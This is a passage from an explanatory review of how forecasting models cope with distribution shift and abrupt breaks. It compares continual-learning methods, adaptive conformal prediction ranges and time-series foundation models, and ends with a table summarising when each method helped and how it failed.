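The results in the right-hand column look impressive only because the best method was chosen after the test. EWC, which trains on one period after another while limiting changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier periods, gained 5 points on readmissions but lost 10 on satellite images. LISA, which trains on blends of examples, had the highest average over the six tasks, but only by about half a point over ordinary training.

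Simply continuing to train on each new period had equally uneven results. It raised the score for research papers from 45.9 to 50.3 but lowered it for deaths in hospital from 72.9 to 63.4. Recent papers reflect a research field's changing vocabulary, but data on patients from earlier periods apparently remained useful for predicting hospital deaths.

Training for change worked far better for the walking robots than for the hospital models. The robots' designers could simulate many more conditions than a hospital has past periods to train on. The robots also adjusted to current conditions, which a model limited to patterns common to every period can't do.

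Neither the hospital study nor *Wild-Time* tests what happens right after an abrupt break. The hospital study grouped its records into three-year blocks, and Yao and colleagues deliberately chose gradual changes for *Wild-Time*. Both studies' results are good evidence against relying on these methods for slow change, but only indirect evidence about sudden change.

### Adjusting the stated uncertainty

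A model that can't predict a break can still give wider ranges for its forecasts after one. Conformal prediction adds ranges to any model's forecasts. If the ranges should miss the actual outcome 10 percent of the time, it makes each one wide enough to have covered 90 percent of the model's recent errors. This works if future errors resemble past ones, but after a break the ranges may be far too narrow.

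Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the width after each outcome. Their method keeps a working error level, which starts at the target:

new level = old level + step × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10 percent and a step of 0.005, each miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next range. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays steady when 10 percent of outcomes fall outside their ranges.

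Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of daily stock volatility. They refitted a standard volatility model to the latest 1,250 trading days and compared adaptive ranges with ranges that kept the working level at 10 percent. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the fixed ranges failed during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive ranges covered close to 90 percent of outcomes throughout, with no more variation than chance would produce. The researchers chose Fannie Mae and three other stocks from 12 because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, so these examples overstate the usual gain. But the adaptive method did well on all 12.

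These coverage figures are averages over 500 trading days, so they can hide a bad month. If the ranges missed on 15 days in a row and otherwise worked as intended, coverage over 500 days would fall only from 90 to 87 percent.

The method's guarantee is also about averages. However the data change, after T outcomes the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(0.9 + 0.005) / (0.005 × T) = 181 / T

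After 1,000 trading days, the share of missed outcomes could still be 18 percentage points too high. It takes 18,100 trading days, or about 72 years, to guarantee that the share is within one point of the target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. For example, a method that covered every outcome on 900 calm days and none on 100 crisis days would exactly meet a 90% coverage target.

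In the worst case, an adaptive range starting at the target could miss 23 times in a row before the working level fell below zero and the range became infinitely wide. That is as long as the fall from peak to low in 2020. With a step of 0.05, this would take only three misses, but the width would fluctuate more in calm periods. The method also does not correct the forecast, so an operator still needs a rule for very wide ranges, such as taking a smaller position.

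### Time-series foundation models

The newest alternative to retraining is a time-series foundation model, a large network trained on many series, such as sales, weather and traffic. It can forecast a new series from recent values without changing its parameters. In principle it could detect a break because it has trained on similar breaks in other series.

Foundation models forecast well in ordinary conditions. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), Google's TimesFM 3.0 had 30 to 49 percent lower errors on short-range forecasts, depending on the type of series, than a rule that repeats the value from one season earlier. Foundation models seem most useful when data are scarce. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared them with classical methods in 8,100 runs on 30 data sets. On small data sets with a seasonal pattern, foundation models were the only good choice when less than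 20 percent of the history was available. With more history, classical methods overtook them on half of these data sets.

This result is encouraging because an operator also has little relevant data right after a break. However, the operator's model also receives misleading data from the old regime, which it has to give less weight. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's success on a new series depended strongly on the fields its training data came from. Even after further training on the new task, foundation models were not consistently much better than small models built for it.

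Time series foundation models, like language-model traders, are difficult to test on past breaks because the test data may be in their training data. *TS-Fault* (2026) warns that training collections often overlap with the public data used in tests, so a good score may reflect memorization. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) also examines such leaks. Removing the test series from the training data is not enough, because related series can contain information about the same break. A model trained on Italian electricity demand from 2020 has information about lockdowns that a French forecaster lacked that March, even if the model was never trained on French data.

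For this reason, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) recommends testing only on periods after a model's training data end. That rules out 2008 and 2020 for most current models, but newer shocks are available. For example, researchers could test a model whose training data end in 2025 on the market turbulence of autumn 2026.

None of these comparisons measures performance separately for the days after a break with a known date. *TS-Fault* tests how models handle corrupted inputs, and the others mostly average over many series and dates. We therefore still don't know whether foundation models handle abrupt breaks better than a simple adaptive forecaster. Run and Ding make a similar objection to tests of agents that adapt through context.

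### Choosing a method

The table brings together these comparisons and the earlier evidence on the same methods.

| Method | What it needs | When it helped | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Old inputs for comparison, but no outcomes | Reordered inputs; deciding when to update a model in Toronto hospitals | Missed changed labels and gave alarms about harmless changes |
| Outcome monitor | Prompt outcomes | Found some changes of every type tested | Missed many changes or gave many false alarms, depending on the settings and the model |
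| Regime classifier | A policy for each regime and past examples of it | One stock backtest, with a return of 34% instead of 26% | Keeps the wrong policy if slow and switches needlessly if fast |
| No change | Nothing | Risk models in two German hospitals during the pandemic | French electricity forecasts in 2020 and subprime default models |
| Scheduled retraining | Recent outcomes | Abrupt and gradual changes in synthetic data and network traffic | Mixes old and new data just after a break |
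| Retraining after an alarm | A reliable detector and enough new data | Malware detection, where it matched a schedule | About 9 points less accurate than a schedule after abrupt changes |
| Short window | Frequent outcomes | British productivity after 2008 | Noisy in calm periods and loses seasonal patterns |
| Online updating | An outcome after each forecast or action | French electricity demand during lockdown | Treated a temporary fall as lasting, and barely adapted when set to weight all data equally |
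| Training for robustness | Varied past data or a good simulator | Walking robots | No consistent gain on hospital records or in *Wild-Time* |
| Adaptive conformal ranges | Prompt outcomes and a rule for acting on wide ranges | Volatility forecasts in 2008 | Can miss for weeks after a break and does not correct the forecast |
| Time-series foundation model | A large and varied training collection | Series with a short history | Old data may mislead it, and past breaks may be in its training data |
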